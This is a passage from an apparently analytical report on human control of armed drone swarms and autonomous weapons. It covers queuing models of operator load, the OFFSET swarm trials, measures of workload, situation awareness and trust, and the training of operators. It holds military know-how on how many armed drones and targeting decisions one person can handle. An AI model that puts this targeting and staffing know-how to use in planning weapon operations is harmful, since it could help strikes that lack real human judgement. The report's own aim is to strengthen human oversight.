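Suppose each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes on average, and the operator takes 45 seconds to decide about it. The fan-out formula gives a maximum of fourteen drones, since 600/45 + 1 is 14.3. With nine drones, the operator spends 405 of every 600 seconds on decisions, or 67.5 per cent of the time, just within the 70 per cent limit.

But requests do not arrive in turn. Engineers have a standard model, M/M/1, for a single server (here, the operator) whose customers arrive at random and take varying lengths of time. In this model:

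> Mean wait = decision time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

For nine drones, the wait before the operator looks at a request is 45 × 0.675 / 0.325, or about 93 seconds. A vehicle driving at 50 km/h covers 1.3 km in that time.

| Drones | Operator busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 40 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.5% | 13 s | 11% |
| 6 | 45% | 37 s | 28% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50 s | 34% |
| 9 | 67.5% | 93 s | 51% |
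| 12 | 90% | 405 s | 82% |

If the project limits the mean wait to 40 seconds, one person can supervise six drones. If it instead requires 95 per cent of requests to wait no longer than 40 seconds, one person can supervise only one drone. With fourteen drones, requests arrive faster than one person can answer them, so the queue keeps growing.

Two of the model's assumptions make a large difference. The first is that decision times vary, which accounts for half of the 93-second mean wait. If every decision took exactly 45 seconds, the mean wait would be about 47 seconds. The second is that a drone keeps sending requests while an earlier request is waiting. If each drone sent no new requests until it got an answer, the mean wait with nine drones would be about 42 seconds, and the 40-second limit would allow eight drones. Whether a drone keeps sending requests depends on the weapon. One circling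 over a busy road will probably keep finding vehicles.

Queues of this kind are familiar in research on unmanned vehicles. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes one for a single operator supervising a mixed team of air, surface and underwater vehicles. The average share of time an operator is busy is not enough to assess such a queue. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots manual tasks, estimates that ten robots would keep one human helper busy between 8.5 and 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warns that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long a robot might wait. It proposes pausing any robot that is waiting for help while the rest carry on.

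For a weapon, pausing has to mean holding fire, because the operator may not see an alert in time. If Operator B, with his twenty drones, spent exactly eight seconds on each alert, he would be busy 89 per cent of the time and an alert would wait 32 seconds on average before he saw it. A minibus doing 40 km/h would travel about 350 metres in that time. Since he has only eight seconds from the alert, he will in practice miss many alerts or approve them without looking.

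### One commander and a hundred robots

The best evidence for much higher ratios comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Between 2017 and 2021, teams took swarms of small drones and ground robots to army training towns and sent them to find and secure a high-value target. Adams, Hamell and Walker studied one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) that one person can.

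Two commanders took turns wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. On the main days the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commander launched a prepared plan and then issued further instructions, called tactics, such as surveying a building. Software could choose which robots went, and the robots found their own routes. In Oregon State University's account of the trials, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

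Over twelve shifts, sensors worn by the commander provided data for a workload estimate every five seconds. Only 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3 per cent, crossed the threshold for overload. The share rose to 16 per cent during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible in the air and on the roads. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, on a windy day when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to send instructions to 30 simulated vehicles. Faults evidently add more to a commander's workload than the number of vehicles does.

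Dealing with vehicles individually also raises workload. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to allocate robots and had to keep specifying them himself. One of the hardest things he did was pick simulated drones out of a staging area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. This was the closest the trial came to a targeting decision, because he had to tell similar objects apart one by one with people at risk.

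The results are impressive, but both commanders had helped develop the system and spent several hours a week using it. One person gave the orders, while others swapped batteries, watched for accidents and relayed messages. Supervising a swarm is mostly visual work, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers had to estimate visual workload with a model.

The trial condition that matters most for human control of weapons is that the targets were printed tags. A tag on a wall or a box stood for a fighter, a civilian or a bomb, and the robot's software identified which by looking up the tag's code, so nobody had to decide whether a man was carrying a rifle or a rake. The trial shows that one trained person can direct a hundred robots around a town, but it did not test whether that person could also judge what the robots found.

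The second OFFSET team reported an even higher ratio at the same exercise, with one user controlling 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*).

### Why a swarm breaks the formula

Fan-out assumes that each machine needs its own share of the operator's attention. Taranta and colleagues explain that the operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, and faster when they have to coordinate. For example, when two vehicles push the corners of a box, the operator has to keep switching between them to push it straight.

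A swarm avoids both problems because the operator directs the group as a whole. The system described in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), which also took part in OFFSET, lets the user mark on a touchscreen where the robots should concentrate, and the robots spread themselves accordingly. Marking the area takes as long for ten robots as for a hundred. The operator in the first example, who spends 30 seconds commanding each group every 270 seconds, can manage nine groups. The fan-out is 9 if each group is one drone and 450 if each group is fifty. The operator's workload is the same in both cases, so the ratio of drones to people doesn't measure it.

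Control over each strike also changes. Someone who sends fifty armed drones to clear a city block has chosen the block and perhaps the kinds of target. The software determines which drone attacks which vehicle and whether that vehicle is of the right kind. That one order might lead to forty attacks on targets the person has never looked at. Treating all forty as a single attack is the loose reading of "attack" that the campaign group Article 36 worried about, here on the scale of one block.

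A person can still decide on each attack if the drones send back requests for approval. The number of drones then matters less than the number of possible targets they find. If the fifty drones find forty possible targets in ten minutes and each takes 45 seconds to judge, every ten minutes brings thirty minutes of work. Three people could keep up only by working without a pause, and keeping everyone busy less than 70 per cent of the time takes five. The swarm may therefore need five people to judge its targets even if one commander can fly it.

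### Ratios in use and in prospect

Ukraine has a strong reason to increase the number of drones per operator, because it is short of soldiers. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, assigns a single operator to a raid of five bomber drones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an assault battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month by flying drones in groups. The operator marks an area on the map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control "only in the final minutes of the mission".

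That last detail distinguishes two ratios that reports usually merge. One person handles a whole group on the way to the front but only one drone at a time in the final stage. If that stage takes three minutes (an invented figure), five drones must arrive at least three minutes apart, or some will circle while they wait, which is dangerous within range of enemy guns. These drones carry supplies, but if they carried bombs, the same arrangement would give the operator a few undivided minutes with each target, far more than Operator B has.

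The word "swarm" further obscures the distinction. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes its routine use for large Russian attacks with Shahed drones, and LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026) defines a swarm by whether the drones cooperate, however many there are. A hundred drones that each follow a separate route need no cooperation, and a hundred operators may have launched them. Manufacturers elsewhere are also advertising more drones per operator. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* (2026) reports an Israeli company's claim to have shown one operator controlling several aircraft.

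American ambitions vary widely. OFFSET required software that could handle at least 250 robots, and Taranta and colleagues say a swarm raises the number of vehicles a soldier can control from one to more than 150. The figure is much smaller for drones that accompany crewed fighters. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, gave a planning figure of two drones for each of about 500 fighters. This may be because the pilot also has to fly the fighter. If flying takes up half of the pilot's time, a limit of 70 per cent leaves 20 per cent for the drones. Drones like those in the first example take 11 per cent each, so the pilot has time for one, and a second would slightly exceed the limit.

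None of these figures for flying shows how many attacks one person can judge. A buyer should ask for that number separately and expect it to be lower.

### Would better autonomy make the limits obsolete?

The case for dropping ratio limits is that they assume drones that cannot manage themselves. If a drone can plan its own route, avoid its neighbours and replace a lost member of the group, the operator has no reason to attend to it. *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020) argues that a swarm that manages itself frees the operator from managing each member, although its researchers had not yet tested the effect on the operator's mental load. OFFSET later largely supported their argument. The argument is persuasive as far as flying is concerned, and a rule that capped the number of drones per pilot would probably be out of date within a few years.

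The case for giving one person more drones is weaker for attacks. Better autonomy lengthens neglect time, and doubling it from 240 to 480 seconds raises the fan-out from 9 to 17. But better autonomy does not shorten the time a person needs to look at a second camera view and notice that a supposed enemy vehicle has children in it, so more drones per person means more requests in the same queue.

Autonomy could reduce the number of requests the operator receives. If better software correctly discarded two out of three, eighteen drones would send no more requests than six do now. Discarding requests this way is fairly safe, because wrongly discarding a target lets it escape, which is less serious than wrongly approving a school minibus as a target. But the gain shrinks if the software removes the easy cases and leaves the doubtful ones. If those take 90 seconds each, an operator with eighteen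 drones is busy 90 per cent of the time, and the average request waits more than thirteen minutes.

The ratio of drones to supervisors is irrelevant if, as Wood thinks, nobody has to supervise a weapon while it acts as long as people have limited it properly beforehand.

Where a person is supposed to decide on each attack, the requirement should limit decisions and leave the number of drones alone:

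> The system SHALL NOT send one operator more than [6] attack requests in any ten minutes, however many drones are flying, and SHALL withdraw any request that has waited longer than [40] seconds.

After a request was withdrawn, the drone would hold fire, look again and send a new request, so the operator would never approve an attack based on an old picture. Testers could verify both numbers from the system's log. Validation would be harder, because the figure of six requests in ten minutes is based on a decision time of 45 seconds, which a project would have to measure with tired operators and ambiguous targets. Requests also bunch together, so many would lapse even at that rate. A commander who loses too many targets that way can add a second operator or search a smaller area.

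## How are workload, situation awareness and trust measured?

The 70 per cent limit on how busy an operator may be uses a crude measure of workload. It counts only the time spent on decisions, so 45 seconds on an obvious tank count the same as 45 seconds on something that might be a school minibus. To find out how hard people are working, what they have understood and how far they rely on a machine, researchers question them, observe their behaviour or record their physical responses. The results often conflict, which makes it hard to choose one for a requirement.

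### Workload

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, how badly they think they did, effort and frustration. The *raw* score is the plain average of the six ratings. The *weighted* score is an average weighted by how much people say each of the six contributes to their workload.

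Suppose Operator B rates a shift with his twenty drones at 80, 10, 95, 50, 70 and 65, in that order. His raw score is 61.7, but it would be 68.5 if he weighted the six ratings as fighter pilots do on average. A requirement that includes a NASA-TLX score therefore has to specify whether the score is raw or weighted.

Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, obtained those weights from 20 F/A-18 pilots and analysed the ratings they gave after 716 simulated missions. Physical demand averaged only 14, and leaving it out barely changed how the missions ranked. Ranking the missions by mental demand, time pressure and frustration alone gave roughly the same order as using all six ratings (a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of that agreement is automatic because the full score includes the same three ratings.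 A shorter form would still make it easier to question crews during an exercise.

A single workload score for a whole mission can hide a brief but critical period of high workload. An operator who has nine quiet minutes and one frantic one may give a moderate rating, even though the minibus appeared in the frantic minute. Researchers can ask for ratings more often. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 Army aviators at a US Army laboratory complete four ten-minute sessions of a desktop exercise that imitates cockpit work: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target with a joystick and balancing fuel tanks. Every 30 seconds, a light and a tone prompted them to rate their workload from 1 to 10. They filled in the NASA-TLX only after each session because it takes too long to complete during a task.

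People often keep up their performance on the main task by working harder, so it can look fine until it collapses. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, explain that measuring performance on the main task would be nearly enough if nobody needed to predict when people will exceed their capacity. A *secondary task* measures how much capacity is left. Army Recognition's *Canada future soldier technologies Cognitive load assessment* describes a Canadian field trial of soldiers' digital equipment in which a device on the wrist vibrated every 18 to 30 seconds and the soldier pressed a button in response. Slow or missed presses suggest that the main task is using up the soldier's attention.

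The method adds to the workload it measures, and its results depend on how people divide their effort. A soldier who decides to ignore the buzzer looks overloaded, and one who concentrates on it may neglect the patrol. For a weapon operator, a tester could use a task already in the job, such as acknowledging radio checks.

Sensors can measure workload without interrupting the task. Vogl and colleagues used a chest strap to record heart signals and a camera below the monitor to track the eyes. They calculated heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, and pupil width, which tends to increase with mental effort. Resting levels differ from person to person, so they first recorded five minutes of rest and then measured changes from that baseline. Pupils also widen in dim light, so they split the rest period between their two screen layouts.

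Lighting and physical exertion can affect sensor readings and are harder to control outside a laboratory. Sensor results can be unclear indoors too. In *Optimizing Performance Based Training*, Crijnen and van Miltenburg (2022) expected practice in a fighter simulator to lower pilots' workload. Performance rose and self-rated workload fell, but the sensor-based measure gave mixed results, possibly because it varied so much between pilots and within the same pilot.

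NATO's HFM-319 group reviewed the available tools for measuring cognitive load in soldiers on foot in *Measuring the Cognitive Load on the Soldier* (Hollands, Albentosa and colleagues, March 2025). The group found that most measures work indoors when people move little, and many work outdoors when movement is limited. They are hardest to use in large exercises in which soldiers move a lot. A project can therefore measure the workload of a drone operator in a command post fairly well, but it will struggle to measure that of an infantry soldier who launches a loitering munition between sprints.

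### Situation awareness

The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described the best-known test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in 1988. It works like this:

1. Analysts list the facts an operator needs in order to decide well.
2. Testers run a simulation and freeze it at moments the operator cannot predict.
3. The screens go blank.
4. The operator answers questions about what is there, what it means and what will happen next.
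5. Software compares the answers with the simulation's own record, and the simulation resumes.

For the robot at the fuel depot, a tester might ask the operator how many people are inside the fence, which of them could be the returning patrol, and who will reach the firing line first if nobody acts. The tester checks the answers against the simulation's record, so the result does not depend on the operator's judgment of his own awareness.

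The score depends on the questions. One of the forecasting questions in the Army aviators' exercise was how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which concerns the experiment's timetable more than the flying. SAGAT also tests memory, so an operator who knows where to find a drone's altitude and checks it when he needs it may do the job well and still fail to recall the number. Testers also need a simulation they can stop, so SAGAT does not suit a live exercise with real vehicles.

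*Real-time probes* avoid the freeze. The tester asks a question over the radio while the screens stay on, and records how accurate the answer is and how long it takes. A quick answer suggests that the operator already had the fact in mind or knew where to find it. A slow answer may mean that the operator has lost track of the situation or is just busy. The question can also redirect the operator's attention, since someone who hears "Are there civilians near the gate?" will look at the gate.

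*Self-ratings* are the easiest measure to collect. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate ten statements on a seven-point scale, covering the demands on their attention, how much attention they had to spare and how well they understood the situation. But people cannot report what they failed to notice, and an operator who mistakes a minibus for a tank would probably rate his understanding highly. SART measures something closer to confidence. It is useful alongside a SAGAT score because an operator who is confident but wrong about the situation is dangerous.

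### Trust

Trust questionnaires measure what people think of a machine. The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine statements, each rated on a seven-point scale, and yields one score for how well people think they understand the system and another for how well they think it performs. Some people trust machines in general, so Vogl and colleagues also gave the aviators a questionnaire about automation beforehand and adjusted for the answers.

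Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how often they accept advice, take over from the machine or check its work. Measuring *calibration* also requires knowing whether the machine was right. Suppose two operators each receive 200 recommendations, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong.

| | Operator C | Operator D |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 128 | 152 |
| Rejected right advice | 32 | 8 |
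| Accepted wrong advice | 32 | 8 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 8 | 32 |
| Accepted in total | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Final decision correct | 136 (68%) | 184 (92%) |

Operators C and D both accept 80 per cent of the advice, and the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, so both would seem perfectly calibrated if a tester compared only these overall rates. But Operator C accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, and he approves four times as many bad attacks as Operator D. A trust questionnaire might not distinguish them either, since both could sincerely report that the machine is good but not perfect. A tester also needs a separate table for each setting, because trust that is well calibrated in one may be badly calibrated in another.

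Behavioural measures of trust can also mislead. In half of the Army aviators' sessions, the software took over tasks without asking, so how long those tasks were automated did not measure trust. Vogl and colleagues also treated longer looks at an automated task as a sign of less trust. But a weapon's designer wants the operator to take a second look at a labelled vehicle, and an operator who does so may still trust the software a good deal.

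### What military trials have measured

The DARPA programme Air Combat Evolution (ACE) studied whether a pilot would let software fly a dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. According to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*, test pilots made several flights in an L-29 training jet at the University of Iowa while cockpit sensors recorded their physical responses.

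Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), from the same university, put nine pilots through nine live-flight scenarios in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*. Each pilot worked on a separate task while an autonomous system flew the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers inferred trust from how often pilots switched the system off, how often they glanced across to check it, and their mental workload, and compared these indicators with conventional questionnaires. Unlike a questionnaire, their measure works during a flight. They left it to future work to distinguish appropriate trust from too much or too little. In terms of the table above, they could count acceptances and rejections but had not yet separated the right advice from the wrong.

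Later work, partly funded by ACE, tried to change how pilots divide their attention. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots do combat tasks during real manoeuvres while software appeared to fly the aircraft but did not. With an aid that guided their attention, the pilots performed better, trusted the system more and had a lower workload. Higher trust is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it, so the performance gain is more useful to a designer.

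Researchers can test whether pilots' trust is deserved by making some of the machines fail. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes a simulator study in which fighter pilots watched four drones in each of six scenarios, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included a drone that made errors. Since the researchers knew which drones were faulty, they could compare each pilot's trust in a drone with how reliable it was.

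The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming) are closer to the decision to attack. At these two-week events in Las Vegas, software teams build aids for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Three took place in 2025.

| Sprint | Task | Results with the software | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Work out which actions are possible and allowed | Decisions took a seventh of the time, with three times as many valid options | Errors about as frequent as the software's |
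| July | Match a weapon to a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds, and 30 times as many options | Accuracy about the same |
| September | Plan a whole course of action | Plans in under a minute, 97% of them workable for the best software | About 19 minutes, 48% workable |

In the April DASH sprint, battle managers fought a scenario with their usual tools and then similar ones with the new software (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). Since everyone used the software second, practice may account for some of the gain. In the July sprint, two companies' software each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A person checking all of one company's solutions in that hour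 would have less than 0.6 seconds for each.

These results are good evidence of speed, but the evidence on trust is thin. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026), Henley quotes a lieutenant who began the September sprint as a sceptic and came to trust the software because its plans were "about 80% solutions". Whether her trust was well judged depends on whether she spotted what was wrong with the other 20 per cent, and nobody reported a test of that.

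An Air Force research unit, the 711th Human Performance Wing, collected workload data in the July 2025 sprint and again in July 2026. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) quotes the lead researcher at the later event as saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can "free up an operator's cognitive resources". The Air Force's announcements give no workload scores to support this. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions in MASH, a larger experiment held in May 2026, though the experiment's director said the data analysis was still under way. Crews can also decide quickly by approving recommendations without checking them, so a buyer interested in human control would need the workload scores and a record of how often crews rejected a bad option.

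### Is there a red line?

Designers would like a *red line*, a level of workload above which people start to fail. The idea is reasonable, since performance tends to be best in a middle band and to fall when people have too much or too little to do. The software in the Army aviators' exercise had a red line built in. A model gave each of 192 task combinations a workload score, and when the total crossed an upper threshold, the software either offered to take a task away or did so automatically. A lower threshold marked underload. But the designers set those thresholds, so the study does not show that people fail there.

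A single workload limit is also unlikely to suit different jobs. The F/A-18 pilots gave simulated air combat an average raw NASA-TLX score of 43, while the Army aviators gave their desktop exercise about 61. A limit of 55 would have allowed the air combat and ruled out the desktop exercise. Both groups probably answered honestly, but people rate a task against others they have known, and neither score measures how close anyone was to making a serious mistake.

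*A Proposed Methodology to Assess Cognitive Overload* suggests the better approach of giving soldiers more technology in steps until their performance drops. Suppose operators wrongly approve 4 per cent of civilian vehicles at four requests in ten minutes, 5 per cent at six, 5 per cent at eight and 17 per cent at ten. The red line for these operators, with this display and these targets, then lies between eight and ten requests. At 45 seconds per request, eight requests keep them busy 60 per cent of the time and ten keep them busy 75 per cent, which fits the 70 per cent rule. The line would move if the operators were tired or the vehicles harder to recognise. Some red lines have been found this way, but each project has to find its own from its operators' errors.

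### Why the measures disagree

The Army aviators' study used most of these measures on the same people, so it shows how little the measures can have in common. It varied whether a panel showed the software's reasoning and whether the software asked before taking over a task, which made four conditions. The table gives the lowest and highest of the four condition averages for each measure.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Clear effect of the design? |
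|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX (0–100) | 59.9 | 62.2 | No |
| Workload rating every 30 seconds (1–10) | 5.0 | 5.5 | No |
| Score on the radio task (0–100) | 41 | 77 | Yes |
| SAGAT, understanding questions | 57% | 85% | Yes |
| SART, self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.5 | No |
| TOAST, how well the system performs (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.2 | No |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 12% | 33% | Yes |

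Measures of what people did or knew changed with the design, but their self-ratings hardly did. Heart and pupil readings showed no clear effect either. With 24 participants, a small but real change in the questionnaire scores could have gone undetected.

The study is weaker evidence about which design is better. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the display without the panel was better for workload and awareness, but their averages for multitasking and for the forecasting questions favour the display with the panel. These were two of the measures that differed most between the displays.

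Measures can give conflicting results even when none of them is faulty. They may cover different lengths of time. For example, a questionnaire may average over ten minutes, while a SAGAT question covers one moment. A person may also keep the task score steady by trying harder, so that only effort and heart rate rise. Sometimes a score changes for more than one reason. The aviators' radio score, for example, may have improved partly because the machine was answering some of the calls.

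Hollands and colleagues advise combining physiological measures, ratings and performance, and working out why they agree, diverge or fail to respond. Divergence can be informative. For example, if operators judge vehicles equally well with six drones and nine, but miss half of their radio checks with nine, they have probably used up their spare capacity, and a tester should expect problems with ten.

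### Are these things real?

Sceptics within human factors make a more basic objection, that "situation awareness" and "trust" are labels for outcomes but are used as if they were causes. For example, a crew is said to have attacked the wrong vehicle because it had lost situation awareness, and the evidence for that loss is the attack itself. The Vincennes case supports the sceptics, because trust explains very little if both too much and too little trust in the ship's system can account for the shooting-down.

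The reply is that a concept is worth using if someone can measure it before the outcome and use it to make a prediction that can fail. A tester can freeze the depot simulation, ask operators where the patrol is, and then let the robot's countdown run. If operators who answered wrongly let the robot shoot the patrol more often than the others, the measure of situation awareness has predicted the outcome. If they do not, the tester has learned that the questions were useless.

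In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a NATO symposium paper, Chiou and Lee agree that concepts should be testable and falsifiable, but they doubt that workload, situation awareness and trust cover enough. Much research on trust treats the operator as an information processor who will do well given the right facts at the right time. In a complicated fight, some facts never arrive, and extra information may tire people so much that they leave their decisions to the machine. Chiou and Lee propose measuring *responsivity*, which is how well a machine anticipates and answers the needs of the person it works with, for instance by warning in time that it cannot do a task. They have five criteria and are developing a scoring sheet, but they have yet to test it on people. Until they do, responsivity is more open to the sceptics' objection than situation awareness is.

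The sceptics are right about requirements. SAGAT and SART are both presented as measures of situation awareness, yet in the aviators' study one score changed and the other did not. If a requirement said only that "the operator shall have adequate situation awareness", a supplier could choose whichever test its product passes.

### What a requirement can cite

A requirement that cites a score, such as "NASA-TLX SHALL NOT exceed 55", has the same weakness. A supplier could meet it with a system that asks almost nothing of the operator, who would then report a pleasant shift in which he approved every attack. A trust score is worse, because a persuasive display can raise it without making the weapon any more reliable. It is safer to cite behaviour under stated conditions:

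> In the last hour of a night shift, with [6] attack requests every ten minutes, trained operators SHALL reject at least [95] per cent of requests in which the second camera shows that the label is wrong, and SHALL accept at least [90] per cent of requests in which the label is right.

This requirement covers workload, situation awareness and trust without naming them. An operator who is overloaded, misunderstands the situation or trusts the label too much will miss wrong labels, and one who trusts it too little will fail the second half of the requirement. The requirement applies only under the conditions it states, but a tester can see what they are.

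When operators fail, a NASA-TLX rating or a SAGAT answer can still help a designer decide whether to cut the number of requests or change the display. Designers can also use scores to compare two designs tried by the same people on the same mission, where differences in how people use a scale matter less.

A score may belong in the requirement itself when the behaviour is too rare to observe, as with a fault that appears once in thousands of requests. The best substitute is then probably a SAGAT question about the fact the decision depends on, such as whether anyone inside the fence is friendly, provided a trial has shown that operators who answer it wrongly go on to make the wrong decision.

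## What must training and staffing provide?

A supplier and a buyer can agree that "trained operators" must reject 95 per cent of wrong labels and still disagree about who counts as trained. NATO's drafts do not define "appropriately trained". To define the term, a project has to decide what trained operators must know, how to check this, how long a check stays valid and how many trained operators the unit needs.

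### What the operator has to know

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire. According to Puscas, confusing and sometimes wrong displays contributed to the two friendly-fire shootings, and the crews lacked training for a system that fires unless somebody objects. A badly trained crew cannot tell when to use its veto, and Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, concluded from experience with such weapons that an automated system with such a crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

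Operators need an accurate *mental model*, an understanding of the machine that lets them predict its behaviour. For Puscas, this includes how jobs are divided between operator and machine, how the machine's behaviour changes from place to place, and where it is weakest. People tend to carry habits from an old interface to a new one, and one expert told her that engineers like to highlight where their system works best. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for a list of known failures and build the training course around it.

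For the invented robot that guards a fuel depot, the course and its exam might look like this:

| The operator must know | At the depot | How to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's limits | The robot judges people by heat and outline and cannot recognise a uniform | Sort recorded scenes into those it can judge and those it can't |
| When it errs | In fog, and when someone carries a long tool | Predict, before the label appears, whether it will be right |
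| When to refuse its advice | When the second camera contradicts the label, or shows too little to check it | Reject wrong labels that testers have planted |
| The legal duties of the role | An intruder who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target | Hold fire although the label "hostile" was right |

The last row is easy to neglect, but a course covering only the machine's mistakes would teach operators that a correct label makes an attack lawful.

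*Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the AutoPractices Project team led by Bode, draws on 49 specialists in technical, military, legal and political fields. It recommends that operators practise cross-checking the machine continuously, in scenarios that include ambiguous cases and failures, and learn what to do if an enemy jams or hacks the system. The toolkit collects expert opinion and sets no training hours or pass marks.

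*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes a method that could supply a pass mark. In a *reliance drill*, the organisers deliberately make an AI system err and check whether its users notice. In the paper's hypothetical military example, operators watching for hostile activity receive faulty AI analysis and have to catch the faults by comparing it with other data. The drill belongs in a dedicated training environment, since a planted error in a real operation could get someone killed.

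### Why a qualification expires

Suppose the depot robot's software gets 20 labels in every 1,000 wrong, all of them in fog. The operator has learned this, checks carefully in fog and catches all 20. The developer then retrains the software on foggy footage. The new version gets only 10 in 1,000 wrong, but they all involve people crouching in clear weather. If she keeps checking only in fog, she misses all 10, so more errors get past her even though the software makes half as many.

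Puscas describes a harder case, a system that keeps learning while in use. Even its developers may not understand how its internal model has changed, and it will learn different things on operations than in the training area, so instructors cannot teach its behavior as fixed. She concludes that armed forces will have to reconsider how long training lasts and how often they update it. The AutoPractices Project recommends adapting the training whenever the system, its interface, the equipment connected to it or its purpose changes, with extra safeguards for systems that learn after deployment. It also advises deciding before development how long a system may run without a review.

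Neither proposal defines which changes should require retraining. Retraining everyone after every change would be wasteful, because a new map colour, for example, does not affect the robot's errors. A project could run the old and new versions on the same library of recorded scenes and let the operators' qualification lapse if the labels differ in more than, say, 1 per cent of scenes. This comparison needs no operators, but it will miss changes that the library does not cover. Whether the weapon itself needs a new certificate is a separate question.

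The rule for requalifying could then be:

> After such a change, an operator SHALL NOT approve attacks until, in a simulator running the new version, the operator has rejected at least [45] of [46] planted wrong labels and accepted at least [90] per cent of the correct ones.

An operator who misses one wrong label in ten has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. One who misses one in fifty has about a 77 per cent chance, so nearly a quarter of good operators would need a second attempt. The unit has to limit attempts, because three attempts would raise the weaker operator's chance of passing to 14 per cent. If one label in twenty is wrong, the drill contains 920 labels. At 45 seconds each, it takes eleven and a half hours, or about two working days with breaks.

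### Does training reduce automation bias?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents did the same aircraft-identification task that the West Point cadets did later, and some of them served as the comparison group for the cadets.

The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining how much they knew about it, had heard of it and had used it. People with the least background changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those in the middle of the range and 16 per cent for those at the top. The higher rate in the middle is worrying because a soldier who has taken a short introductory course probably belongs there.

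The curve is weaker evidence about training than it looks. The advice was right or wrong at random, so a changed answer could be a sensible correction. The survey also gave no one training in AI. It compared people who already differed, and only 25 of them answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there were few experts at the top of the scale. The results for people who did badly in the practice rounds are more useful. About half of the changes made by those with little background in AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

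Skill at the task also mattered. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since skilled people have fewer mistakes to correct. But the skilled also took more notice of whether the AI had finished its testing, changing their answers about 20 per cent of the time when it had and 16 per cent when it had not. The least skilled did so at about the same rate either way. An operator who can recognise a tank unaided has some basis for doubting a label. Puscas warns that such skills fade when a reliable machine does the work, so a training plan should include regular practice with the labels switched off.

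In the later survey, the cadets had more background in AI than the public and did better in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct against 52). Yet when Kahn and colleagues allowed for both, along with age, sex and attitudes to AI, the cadets still followed wrong advice less often, and neither background nor practice score predicted who would follow it. They assumed that background has a straight-line effect, so they could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the larger survey. The cadets' advantage may come from their training, but it may also come from the kind of person who goes to West Point or from the three years between the surveys. The cadets were also more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people.

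Experience with reliable automation can increase automation bias. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A sergeant may have watched a system be right 500 times in a row, which a cadet in a twelve-minute survey has not. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. Until a study measures soldiers before and after training, the case for drills is stronger than the case for lectures about AI, because a drill at least shows what each operator does when the machine is wrong.

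### Crews, shifts and relief

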